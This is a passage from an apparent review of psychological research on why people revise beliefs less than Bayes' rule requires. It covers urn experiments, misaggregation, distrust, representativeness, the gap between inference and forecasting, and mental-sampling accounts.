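The third row is Edwards's problem, and 74% is a typical human answer to it. The last row fits the intuition that 52 red chips out of 100 are weak evidence. The person also never becomes certain, however many chips she sees. If 70% of them are red, her confidence stays below 84.5%.

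People's answers depend on sample size in the same way. Griffin and Tversky's problems included samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. In each sample, one outcome occurs three more times than the other, so the correct answer is the same, but the median answers were less extreme for the larger samples.

Benjamin and his co-authors suggest that this disbelief helps other errors persist. A person who overrates her abilities can keep doing so despite a lifetime of contrary experience, because no amount of evidence can fully convince her. The effect depends on how she groups the evidence. If she treats a hundred chips as one sample, she learns very little from them, but if she revises her belief after each chip, she reaches the same belief as a Bayesian. Experiments that show the chips one at a time should therefore find no underinference, but they do find it.

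People do have some understanding of the law of large numbers. In 1990, Well, Pollatsek and Boyce told students about two centres that measure the heights of conscripts, one seeing 25 men a day and the other 100. Asked which centre's average on a given day would be closer to the national one, 59% correctly chose the larger. When other students were asked which centre would have more days with an average above six feet, only 8% correctly chose the smaller. The students seem to know that larger samples give more accurate averages, but not to see that extreme averages must therefore be rarer in larger samples.

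Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suspect that people misunderstand the question, and describe how individuals vary within one sample when asked how the averages of many samples would vary. Sedlmeier's participants drew almost the same curve for the heights of soldiers as other participants drew for the average heights of groups of soldiers. If people do misunderstand the question, the flat distributions are partly answers to a different one, and it is less clear that people use them when making inferences from chips.

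### Combining the evidence badly

Edwards came to favour misaggregation, writing in his 1968 chapter that "the major cause of conservatism is human misaggregation of the data" (quoted in Sommer and Hemmer's poster *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating*). On this view, people understand what each chip means but fail to combine the evidence correctly.

Edwards based part of his case on the regularity described above. If *c* for a given bag stays about the same whatever mixture of chips is drawn, it looks like a constant of the mental process that combines the evidence. But he saw that misperception could also keep *c* about the same. If people flatten every sampling distribution by raising its probabilities to a fixed power below 1, then with mirror-image bags the likelihood ratio is raised to the same power, which is *c*.

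Better support came from experiments that asked people for both the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and their overall odds. Du Charme lists eight of these, set in simulated military intelligence, medical diagnosis and abstract laboratory tasks. In all eight, applying Bayes' rule to people's own likelihood ratios produced better odds than the ones they estimated directly. Du Charme favoured a different explanation of conservatism but found the agreement among the results impressive.

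Edwards designed a "probabilistic information processing" system for the US Air Force on the principle that if people combine evidence badly, a machine should do it for them. People judged how much more probable each report was under one hypothesis than under another, and a computer multiplied the ratios. In a large simulation of military threats, Edwards rated the system at least twice as efficient as the best of three alternatives, and four or five times as efficient as one that resembled the practice of the time.

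Nobody could calculate the correct odds in that simulation, so nobody could check whether the system's answers were accurate. In a smaller laboratory task where the correct odds could be calculated, the computer's odds were sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, but far better than the odds people produced unaided.

Benjamin has two doubts about this kind of evidence. First, a person who judges a report three times as probable under one hypothesis as under another may be unsure of that ratio or state it with some error, and applying Bayes' rule to the stated number is then the wrong standard. Second, multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Two reports of the same convoy provide little more evidence than one, so a person who sensibly counts them as one will look conservative compared with a computer that multiplies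 their ratios. The experimenters rarely asked enough questions to find out whether participants saw the evidence as independent.

Researchers are still trying to identify which step is faulty. Sommer and Hemmer are using Edwards's sample of eight chips of one color and four of another, shown either all at once or one at a time, to separate how people revise a belief from how they evaluate a body of evidence. Saeed (2026), in *Decomposing Belief Updating*, registered an experiment that asks participants for likelihoods as well as posteriors, so that an error can be traced to either estimating the likelihoods or using them to update.

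### Underinference from a single chip

People infer too little even from single signals, with a *c* of about 0.70 in Benjamin's pooled data. Yet when the priors are equal, a single signal leaves hardly anything to misperceive or combine. To misperceive the sampling distribution for one red chip, a person would have to think that the chance of drawing red from a 70% red urn is something other than 70%. Benjamin finds this implausible, though he knows of no direct evidence on it. Combining the chip with the prior only requires multiplying a likelihood ratio of 7/3 by prior odds of 1.

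Benjamin nevertheless counts this result in favour of misaggregation, because a formula that shrinks every likelihood ratio also shrinks the ratio for one chip. The formula fits the result, but its psychological justification was that people find it hard to combine several pieces of information, and a single chip provides only one.

The early evidence on this point is inconsistent. Du Charme cites three experiments in which people's first revision was nearly optimal and only later revisions fell short of optimal. That pattern would fit misaggregation well, because with equal priors people have little to combine until they see the second chip.

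Du Charme also objected that neither explanation gives a reason why *c* should be lower for more diagnostic chips. Neither requires people to be conservative, because someone who misjudges likelihoods or multiplies badly could just as easily update too much. Du Charme also pointed to three experiments in which conservatism did not appear. The urn in these could contain any proportion of red from 0 to 100%, and participants estimated the proportion by giving a range or a whole distribution, instead of choosing between two hypotheses. Their answers were either close to optimal or too extreme.

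### Avoiding extreme answers

Du Charme proposed that people process the evidence well enough but avoid extreme numbers when they report the result. He tested this in two experiments. The data came from one of two overlapping bell curves, and participants revised their odds as the data arrived. Their odds were almost exactly right when the correct log odds lay between −1 and +1, but too moderate beyond that range. Making the curves more familiar or the data more diagnostic did not change the pattern.

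This reluctance to give extreme answers explains several findings. Larger samples and more diagnostic chips push the correct answer out of the range where people answer accurately, so *c* falls. A first chip usually leaves the correct answer inside that range, so the first revision is about right. The reluctance could also look like base-rate neglect, because a person who avoids extreme answers will seem to ignore an extreme prior.

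One of Du Charme's results fits less well with a dislike of extreme numbers. When he set prior odds that were not even, the range of accurate answers shifted to centre on the new prior. If people were only avoiding extreme numbers, that range should have stayed in the same place on the scale. The shift suggests that people were reluctant to move far from where they had started, which is hard to distinguish from giving accumulated evidence too little weight. Du Charme left both readings open. In *Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, Wheeler and Edwards tested all three explanations, also with bell curves, and reached the opposite conclusion, that people are conservative because they combine pieces of evidence incorrectly.

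In 1975, Donnell and Du Charme told participants the correct posterior after each of 60 problems, and underinference disappeared, mostly within the first ten. They then gave the same people a new type of problem that untrained people usually get right. The trained participants overinferred, because they had learned to give more extreme answers without getting better at judging evidence.

However, a distortion in reporting cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, people would report the same answer to any two problems with the same correct answer. Griffin and Tversky's samples with a surplus of three all had the same correct answer, but people were less confident after ten out of seventeen than after three out of three. The cause of that difference must have acted before they chose a number.

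### Distrusting the source

Participants might also apply Bayes' rule correctly but doubt what they have been told. Du Charme had mentioned this as one form of misperception, in which people assume that the chips come from a different process than the one the experimenter describes. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, treated it as a separate explanation. They note that the draws in the classic experiments were often not random, because the experimenter could find a chip of the desired colour by touch. A participant who suspected this had good reason to discount the draws.

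Suppose she thinks that only half the draws are informative, and that the other half come out red or blue with equal probability whichever urn it is. The chance of seeing a red chip if the urn is mostly red is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

and it is 0.4 if the urn is mostly blue. The likelihood ratio for each red chip falls from 2.33 to 1.5. In Edwards's problem, a surplus of four red chips now gives odds of 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, and the right answer falls from 97% to about 84%.

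Most people answer between 70% and 80%, so they would have to be more suspicious than this. An answer of 80% corresponds to trusting about 43% of the draws, and 70% to trusting about a quarter. That is a lot of suspicion for an ordinary laboratory task, but it is not enough to rule out this explanation. Trusting half the draws has exactly the same effect as believing that the urns are split 60 to 40, so we cannot tell from people's answers which of the two is happening.

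Corner and colleagues tested their idea by computer simulation. The simulated participant is a perfect Bayesian who treats the experimenter as a witness who reports red 60% of the time when the random draw was red and 40% of the time when it was blue. The participant starts with equal priors and sees ten red chips in a row, from either a 60% or a 70% bag. For the 70% bag, a report of red has a probability of 0.54 if the bag is mostly red and 0.46 if it is mostly blue, a likelihood ratio of only 1.17.

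The simulated participant was conservative with both bags, more so with the 70% bag, and to the same degree after every draw. Phillips and Edwards had reported the same pattern in people. But the simulated difference between the bags is very small, since the simulation's assumptions give a *c* of about 0.20 for the 60% bag and 0.19 for the 70% bag. Choosing a level of trust that matches the *c* of 0.52 that Phillips and Edwards's participants had for the 70% bag makes the comparison fairer.

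| Bag | *c* in people | *c* with that level of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 85% | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Distrust lowers *c* for more diagnostic chips, as it should, but by far too little. This kind of distrust also cannot raise *c* above 1.

The simulated participant also doubts each chip separately, so, like any Bayesian, she responds only to the surplus of one color over the other. She would give the same answer after seeing three chips out of three in one color as after seeing ten out of seventeen. Corner and colleagues admit that separate doubts are arguably unrealistic when one experimenter makes all the draws. They defend the assumption by arguing that a participant cannot know how the experimenter might be departing from the description.

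Some evidence suggests that distrust matters in other experiments. McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004) studied tasks in which people's confidence had seemed irrational. Participants' answers agreed with the standard of correct performance once that standard included a measure of how much they believed the materials.

### A theorem about incomplete trust

Almost any answer can be made consistent with Bayes' rule by assuming that the person distrusts the information in a particular way. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, therefore asked what behaviour would reveal that a person distrusts her information but is otherwise rational. They consider someone who is told how probable each signal is under each hypothesis and then chooses between options whose payoffs depend on which hypothesis is true. They show that she follows Bayes' rule and fully believes what she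 was told if and only if her choices meet certain conditions.

- If she prefers one option to another when the signal comes from one process, and also when it comes from a second process, she still prefers it when a lottery decides which process is used. A bookmaker could exploit anyone who broke this condition.
- Signals that did not occur make no difference to her choice. Nor do the likelihoods under hypotheses for which the two options pay the same.
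- Making a signal less informative moves her preferences towards those she had before it.
- Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Making a signal ten times rarer under every hypothesis changes nothing. Noor and Yang call this *Homogeneity*.

There is also a technical condition, which rules out, for instance, a person who never changes her mind.

Their main theorem concerns a person who meets all the conditions except Homogeneity. She must still be following Bayes' rule, but with the likelihoods

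τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood

where τ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is her trust in what she was told, and the alternative is her own theory of where the signal came from. The proof needs at least four hypotheses, but the formula can be used with two.

Noor and Yang illustrate the idea with a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. The request is probably genuine if the sibling often texts, but it may suggest a scam if the sibling nearly always phones, even if the stated likelihood ratio between needing money and not needing it is the same in both cases. The rarer a signal is under the stated model, the more plausible another explanation becomes.

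Grether's formula, with its weights *c* and *d*, satisfies Homogeneity, as do several other models of biased updating. With fixed weights, these models cannot produce an effect of rarity, so such an effect is evidence for distrust. Beach found one with lettered cards. People inferred less from the rare letter (3% and 6% in the two decks) than from the common one (16% and 32%). Noor and Yang cite a similar result from Saeed. Suppose a person has 90% trust, and under her alternative theory the letter turns up 10% of the time with either deck. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.94 for the common letter, but to 1.73 for the rare one.

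The theorem also suggests a more realistic version of Corner and colleagues' idea, in which the participant doubts the sample as a whole. Kahneman and Tversky's two decks of cards show how much difference this makes. Suppose one person believes that half the individual cards are uninformative, and another believes there is a 50% chance that the whole sample is rigged, in which case every possible count of marked cards is equally likely.

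| Sample | Bayes' rule | Median answer | Doubts each card | Doubts the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 80% | 68% | 66% | 68% |
| 8 to 4 | 94% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| 40 to 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 99.9% | 88% |

The person who doubts each card is nearly certain after sixty cards, but the person who doubts the whole sample is less certain because the sample might still be rigged. The second person's answers are closer to real people's answers, though hers rise with sample size and real people's hardly do.

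Noor and Yang prove that an alternative theory which carries no information about the hypotheses always produces conservatism. An informative alternative can produce the opposite, because a person who suspects that the signal is more reliable than she was told will infer too much from it. A study that does not specify the alternative can therefore accommodate errors in either direction.

The theorem also does not identify the cause of the behaviour it describes. Noor and Yang mention that a person may depart from the stated likelihoods because she made no effort to understand them. They cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not fully confident in the information they received. Some may have been suspicious, and others careless or confused.

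### What would count against distrust

The most direct test is to remove the grounds for suspicion. Corner and colleagues suggested letting participants make the draws themselves, which had reduced apparent base-rate neglect in an experiment by Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank. If people remained just as conservative after watching every draw, doubts about the drawing could not be the reason. They might still doubt the contents of the urn, so a stricter test would have them count the chips, mix them and then draw. If they still answered 75%, distrust could not explain it.

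Some existing results count against the explanation that participants distrust what they are shown or told. In the experiments that Edwards used to support misaggregation, people judged the likelihood ratios themselves, so any distrust of the reports should already have lowered those ratios. Their overall odds still fell short of what the ratios implied, although Benjamin's doubts about independence and error apply here too. The three experiments with nearly optimal first revisions also conflict with this explanation, because a participant who distrusts the draws should discount the first one as much as the rest. Phillips and Edwards's participants also inferred too much from the 55% bag, and suspicion of the experimenter would not cause that.

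## The view that people use heuristics instead of Bayes' rule

Edwards and most of his critics agreed that people attempt something like the Bayesian calculation, and argued about which part goes wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded in 1972 that people do not attempt it, and so are not Bayesians at all, even conservative ones. On this view, somebody who answers 75% to Edwards's problem has judged how much the sample looks like one from a mostly red urn, which is an easier question, rather than working out 97% and then giving a more cautious answer.

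### Judging by resemblance

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described the *representativeness heuristic*. A heuristic is a simple rule that usually gives a serviceable answer. People who use this one judge the probability that something belongs to a class, or came from a source, by how closely it resembles that class or source. One example is Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. People rank his possible occupations in the same order by probability as by similarity. Farmers far outnumber librarians, which should lower the probability that Steve is a librarian, but it doesn't affect how closely he resembles one.

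The heuristic therefore predicts errors wherever probability depends on something that resemblance does not, such as prior odds. In an experiment with descriptions like Steve's, participants judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. One group believed that the descriptions came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other believed the reverse. Each description has the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so their posterior odds should differ by the same factor as their prior odds, (7/3)/(3/7), or 5.44. But the two groups gave essentially the same answers, so their *d* in Grether's formula was close to 0.

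One description, of a married man of 30 called Dick, was written to contain nothing relevant to his profession. Both groups gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer, although they had correctly answered 70% and 30% when given no description. The irrelevant description therefore made their estimates less accurate. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) had made the general claim that people choose the outcome that best represents their impression of the case, with little or no regard for its prior probability.

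Judging probability by resemblance also leaves out sample size. Suppose a town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Which will record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys? Of 95 undergraduates, 53 thought the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The right answer is the smaller hospital, which should have about 55 such days, compared with about 25 at the larger. But 60% boys is equally unlike the general population at either hospital, so judging by resemblance gives the same answer for both.

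The nearly constant answers in the card problem fit the same reasoning. On this view, conservatism results from a method that ignores how much evidence there is, not from caution.

### The law of small numbers

In *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) separated the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge probabilities by resemblance, from another idea that had gone by the same name, that people might expect samples to resemble their source more closely than they do. Somebody could hold this mistaken belief about chance without using the heuristic.

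Tversky and Kahneman (1971) had described the belief ten years earlier in *Belief in the law of small numbers*. They argued that people expect even small samples to closely match the population they come from, as if the law of large numbers applied to small samples too. In their example, the average IQ of eighth graders in a city is 100. A researcher picks 50 of these children at random, and the first one she tests has an IQ of 150. What average should she now expect for the whole sample?

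Many people say 100. But the other 49 children are still a random selection, so their expected average is 100, and the expected average for all 50 is

(150 + 49 × 100) / 50 = 101

For the answer to be 100, the remaining children would have to average just under 99, as though their scores had to make up for the first one. Gamblers make the same mistake, known as the *gambler's fallacy*, when they think that black is due after a run of red at roulette. Further scores dilute an unusual one but do not tend to cancel it, so in a sample of 500 children the score of 150 would still raise the expected average by a tenth of a point.

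Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found that participants doubted the law of large numbers, expecting too much variation in large samples. The same participants also exaggerated how often short sequences of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails.

Expecting too little variation in small samples should make people infer too much from them. Matthew Rabin showed why in a 2002 model of a person who imagines chips being drawn from a small urn and forgets that each one is put back. Suppose the urn has seven red chips and three blue, and she sees two reds in a row. She thinks the probability of this is 7/10 × 6/9, or 46.7%. For an urn with three reds and seven blues, she thinks it is 3/10 × 2/9, or 6.7%. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 7, whereas the correct one is 5.4. The same mistake makes her overestimate the chance of blue after a red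 and become too confident, after two reds, that the urn is mostly red. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, reviewed several explanations of how people judge such sequences and preferred Rabin's.

Trained researchers also misjudge probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman told 84 psychologists about an experiment on 20 people that had just reached statistical significance, and asked how probable it was that a further ten people would give a significant result on their own. The median answer was about 85%, while a reasonable estimate is 48%. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that these respondents could not be called conservative in Edwards's sense, since they were more certain than the data justified.

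In urn experiments, most people infer too little even from small samples. The law of small numbers may well describe how people imagine random sequences, but it predicts that they will infer too much from small samples, which is the opposite of the main finding.

### Strength and weight

Tversky returned to the puzzle with Dale Griffin in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012, a later edition of their 1992 article), which distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, and weight is how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from a teacher who barely knew the student has high strength but low weight. In an urn problem, strength is the proportion of red chips in the sample, and weight is the sample size.

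On their account, people first form an impression from the strength of the evidence and then adjust it too little for the weight. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, note that this explains why people are overconfident when the evidence is extreme but scanty and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful.

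A made-up example shows how one habit can produce both errors. Suppose someone first judges any sample proportion as if it came from five chips, then makes half the necessary adjustment for the real sample size (on a logarithmic scale). For urns of 60% and 40%, she would answer as follows.

| Sample | Bayes' rule | First impression, half adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 77% | 83% |
| 4 out of 5 | 77% | 77% |
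| 6 out of 9 | 77% | 71% |
| 10 out of 17 | 77% | 66% |

Griffin and Tversky's participants showed the same decline in confidence across these four samples. The account fits the urn data better than pure representativeness does, because it allows sample size some influence. But it does not specify where the first impression comes from or how large the adjustment will be. The five chips and the half adjustment are arbitrary, and a person who started with a sample of fifty would infer too much from all four samples.

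### Inference and forecasting

The psychologists who expected their results to replicate were predicting a future outcome, while Edwards's students were judging a hidden fact, the make-up of a bag. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, had the same people do both tasks with the same evidence, and their results suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

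The 279 online participants read about imaginary firms, each either good or bad. A good firm's stock price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a wide spread around both averages. Participants knew how many of the 20 firms in a pool were good, and they saw one month's growth for a firm picked at random from that pool. In one part of the experiment they gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another they forecast its growth the following month.

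The correct answer to both questions is the same number. If a firm has a 55% chance of being good, its expected growth next month is 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 0, or 55. The instructions gave participants this formula, and they had to pass a test on it before starting, but their two answers were very different.

| Task | Revised too little | About right | Revised too much | Average revision (correct: 23.3) |
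|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the firm's type | 60.8% | 15.2% | 24.1% | 14.3 points |
| Forecasting its growth | 39.7% | 6.4% | 53.9% | 32.7 points |

This counts against explanations that attribute the error to how people read the evidence or how much they trust it. Someone who doubts the growth figure, or underestimates how informative it is, should revise too little in both tasks.

Fan and colleagues tested whether participants made the inference properly and then slipped in converting it into a forecast. They had another 100 people make each forecast with their own inference still on the screen, so that they only had to retype the number. The gap was no smaller, with an average revision of 10.1 points for inferences and 29.8 for forecasts. When forecasting, participants also took almost no account of how noisy the growth figures were. For a given figure, each extra 10 points of standard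 deviation should have reduced the revision by about 4.3 points, but it reduced the revision by 1.6 points for inferences and only 0.2 for forecasts.

The researchers concluded that people use different simplifying rules in the two tasks. They identified three of these rules from answers that recurred unusually often. Suppose half the firms in the pool are good, the standard deviation is 100 and the growth figure is 70. This is weak evidence that the firm is good, and the correct answer to either question is about 55.

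| Rule | Answer in this example | Share of inferences | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior | 50 | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| Treat the more likely type as certain | 100 | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Repeat the figure just seen | 70 | 3.2% | 11.9% |

Fan and colleagues call the second rule *exact representativeness* because people who use it assume that a firm that looks good is good. They call the third rule *naive extrapolation*. Both rules are common in forecasts but rare in inferences.

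The researchers propose that people rely on whichever number in the problem most resembles the one they have to give. A forecast of growth resembles last month's growth and the average growth of a good firm, but a probability resembles neither. The researchers tested this explanation by rewording the questions. In one version, they replaced the firm's type with its "profitability", a long-run average of either 0 or 100, and showed participants its profit for one month, so that the inference was now a number of the same kind as the evidence. The two rules together accounted for about a third of inferences, and the average revision rose to 31.0 points, above the correct 23.9. In another version, participants gave the probability that revenue would rise instead of a growth forecast. The gap between inferences and forecasts disappeared, with average revisions of 14.3 and 13.6 points respectively,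 both well below the correct 23.1.

Timing also seemed to matter. Given the same kind of evidence, people revised by 44.9 points when forecasting next month's growth, but by only 27.9 when estimating the previous month's. Fan and colleagues mention similarity but not timing in the abstract of the 2026 journal version.

The three rules don't account for everything. About 62% of inferences and 45% of forecasts fit none of the patterns the researchers looked for. Leaving out every case where someone used exact representativeness or naive extrapolation shrinks the gap between the tasks by 36%. When the evidence was only that the price had gone up or down, which is closer to drawing a chip, forecasts moved too little on average, though still more than inferences did. The gap appears to be more general than overreaction in forecasting.

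### Two replies about how people get their information

Some psychologists object that these errors reflect how experimenters present problems. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that nobody can show the mind lacks a Bayesian procedure without specifying what form of information that procedure would work on, and they thought percentages were the wrong form.

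In a standard problem about breast cancer screening, 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 7.8%, but in 1982 David Eddy reported that most of the physicians he had asked said 70% to 80%. *Natural frequencies* present the same facts as counts of people. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of these test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so eight of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer.

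In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's problems, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians also reached the Bayesian answer 46% of the time when given frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found lower averages: 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

People do much better when the problem gives counts instead of percentages, though most still get the answer wrong. The improvement is evidence against the idea that people cannot reason as Bayes' rule requires. But the counts also remove most of the calculation. Somebody who reads that eight women have cancer and test positive no longer has to multiply 80% by 1%, because the count already includes the base rate. Edwards, who blamed misaggregation (errors in combining evidence), would have expected this to help. The result therefore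 doesn't show whether people given percentages are attempting Bayes' rule or using a heuristic.

The other objection is that the results depend partly on whether people experience the evidence first-hand. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, point out that psychologists in the 1960s found adults to be roughly Bayesian but conservative, while those in the 1970s found them incapable of following Bayes' rule. They argue that an important part of this difference comes from how the experiments presented the evidence. Many of the earlier ones let people watch it arrive, whereas the later ones mostly gave them a written summary.

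Schulze and Hertwig also draw on research with infants, who have to be tested without written summaries. In one experiment, eight-month-olds watched someone draw five balls from a closed box and then saw the box's contents. They looked longer when the contents did not match the sample, which suggests surprise. Schulze and Hertwig take such results as signs of an early grasp of statistics. Yet a baby who relied entirely on representativeness would also pass this test, because noticing that a mostly red sample doesn't match a mostly white box is a judgment of resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky never denied that people are good at such judgments.

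The adult evidence supports Schulze and Hertwig's case better, since sample size has more influence in urn experiments when people see the chips one at a time. But Edwards's students watched every chip come out of the bag and were still conservative, so experience did not remove the basic error. Schulze and Hertwig themselves say that experience is not the only factor and can sometimes make reasoning worse.

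### How much representativeness predicts

In Benjamin's pooled data, sample size and prior odds affect people's judgments, though less than they should under Bayes' rule. This contradicts the original form of the representativeness heuristic, which predicted that neither would have any effect because people judge only by resemblance.

By 1981, Tversky and Kahneman had replaced what they called the "extreme hypothesis" with a more moderate one, that resemblance strongly influences judgments but does not completely determine them. They added that the size of the bias depends on the problem, the design of the experiment, the sophistication of the participants and any hints in the wording. The moderate hypothesis is more believable, but it no longer predicts how large the bias will be. It predicts that people will give too little weight to sample size and prior odds, but not whether they will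 give them half the proper weight or a tenth.

The meaning of "resemblance" is also less clear than it seems. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn that is two-thirds one colour and one-third the other. Most people think that four red balls and one white are better evidence for a mostly red urn than twelve red and eight white, although the correct odds are 8 to 1 for the smaller sample and 16 to 1 for the larger. This is supposed to be because people go by the proportion of red balls. But the larger sample, at 60% red, is closer to the urn's 67% than the smaller, at 80%. If resemblance means closeness to the source, people should have preferred the larger sample. Resemblance must mean something else to predict their choice, perhaps how much better the sample fits a mostly red urn than a mostly white one.

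Researchers can avoid some of this vagueness by asking one group of people how representative each outcome is and another how probable it is. The two groups put Steve's possible occupations in the same order, but the theory has no formula for converting that order into probabilities. *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* raises another difficulty, that ignoring base rates and sample size is different from judging by resemblance. People could rely on resemblance and still correct for both. The review also finds that base rates and sample size affect how confident people are in their judgments, even when they have too little effect on the judgments themselves.

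More specific rules do make numerical predictions, which can be proved wrong. One such rule, reporting the proportion in the sample, comes close to the median answers in the card problem. But it predicts an answer of 100% after a single red chip, when people usually give less than the correct 70%. The rules in Fan and colleagues' experiment also imply an exact answer for each problem, but their theory has no way to calculate how many people will use each rule. It correctly predicted which way the two rewordings would change people's answers, but not that one would eliminate the gap while the other would leave a difference of seven points.

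## The view that people judge from a few mental samples

Other researchers think that people approximate Bayesian reasoning by sampling. On this view, a person judges how likely an event is by remembering or imagining a few cases and seeing how often it happens in them. Her underlying beliefs may fit the evidence well, but her estimate reflects them only roughly because it relies on so few cases.

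### Replacing calculation with random draws

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to two urns because there are only two hypotheses. Diagnosis is harder because a patient may have any combination of diseases. Eight diseases allow 256 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. To find the exact probability of one combination, a doctor must multiply its prior by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of these products for all the combinations. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) use this example in *Where do hypotheses come from?* to show why exact calculation is infeasible when there are many possible hypotheses.

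Statisticians who face the same difficulty draw random samples from the posterior instead of calculating it. If 70 of 100 sampled explanations of the symptoms include food poisoning, they estimate its probability at 70%.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people do something similar. Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts on sticks. To judge her chances, a player can recall earlier throws or imagine new ones. Each remembered or imagined throw is a *mental sample*. She needs to be able to imagine throws realistically, but she doesn't need a number for her chances stored in her head. Sanborn (2025), in *Bayesian Brains Without Probabilities*, suggests that a supposedly rational brain may do so badly on simple probability questions because it never represents or calculates probabilities.

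Sampling would explain why people's choices vary. Suppose one of two buttons is correct 70% of the time. The best strategy is to press that button every time, but many people press it on only about 70% of trials. Someone who imagined one outcome per trial and acted on it would produce this pattern. Someone who imagined five outcomes and followed the majority would press the better button 84% of the time.

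Mental sampling would also explain some errors that Tversky and Kahneman attributed to how easily examples come to mind. They asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, so they would appear too often in a mental sample. In *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, Nick Chater and colleagues hope to explain representativeness in a similar way.

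### Few observations of the world

People also take small samples of the world, as distinct from mental samples. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) discusses experiments in which participants choose between two boxes on a screen. Each click on a box shows a random payoff from it. Participants can click as often as they like before making a final choice for real money, but they typically stop after about seven clicks on each box.

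Suppose box A has a 10% chance of paying $32 and otherwise pays nothing, while box B always pays $3. Box A pays 20 cents more on average. But seven draws from it have a 48% chance of all paying nothing, which would make it look $3 worse. Small samples exaggerate the difference between options, which makes choosing easier, and Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that this is one reason people stop drawing so early.

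Relying on a few samples reduces accuracy less than one might expect. Hertwig and Pleskac used 1,000 random pairs of gambles to simulate a person who draws from two boxes and always picks the one with the higher average. She picked the better box about 60% of the time after one draw from each and 81% after seven. Going from ten draws to twenty added only two percentage points. *Does decision quality always increase with the size of information* (2006) reports simulations and experiments in which small samples even had an advantage, because people chose only when the apparent difference passed a threshold.

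Small samples work less well for rare events. In one study that Hertwig and Pleskac review, in half of the trials participants never saw the rare outcome. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the biggest reason people who draw from the boxes choose differently from people who read the probabilities. Some difference remained even when the draws matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

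Participants in Edwards's urn problem see all twelve chips, so a shortage of observations cannot explain their answers. If small samples are the cause, people must draw those samples in their minds after seeing the evidence.

### Misreading the samples

Sampling alone does not explain why people's estimates are pulled towards 50%. If people estimated an event's probability in the obvious way, as the share of their mental samples in which it occurs, their answers would vary from one occasion to the next but would be correct on average.

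*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) attributes the pull to random errors in reading memory. In their model, each remembered episode carries a marker that shows whether the event happened. A person estimates the event's probability by counting markers, but has a small, fixed chance of misreading each one. Costello and Watts call this chance *d*, but this report already uses *d* for the weight on the prior odds, so it uses *m* here.

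Let *p* be the estimate she would give if she made no errors. She reads an episode as containing the event either because it did and she read it correctly, which has probability *p*(1 − *m*), or because it did not and she misread it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*m*. Adding these gives

average estimate = (1 − 2*m*)*p* + *m*

If each sample has a 10% chance of being misread, people will on average estimate a probability of 5% as 14% and a probability of 95% as 86%, while their estimate of a 50% probability will stay at 50%. Events and non-events are equally likely to be misread, but when an event is rare, there are many more non-events to misread. Estimates are therefore pulled toward 50%, which Costello and Watts call conservatism.

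The same formula explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Suppose a football team has a 5% chance of finishing first and a 5% chance of finishing second. With *m* at 10%, a fan's average estimates are 14% for each, or 28% in total, but only 18% for finishing in the top two. In general, splitting an event into *n* separate parts adds (*n* − 1)*m* to the total. But the formula predicts that the average estimates for an event and its opposite, such as rain and no rain, add up to 100%, and people's do.

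Costello and Watts used this kind of cancellation to argue against heuristics. In probability theory, for any two events A and B,

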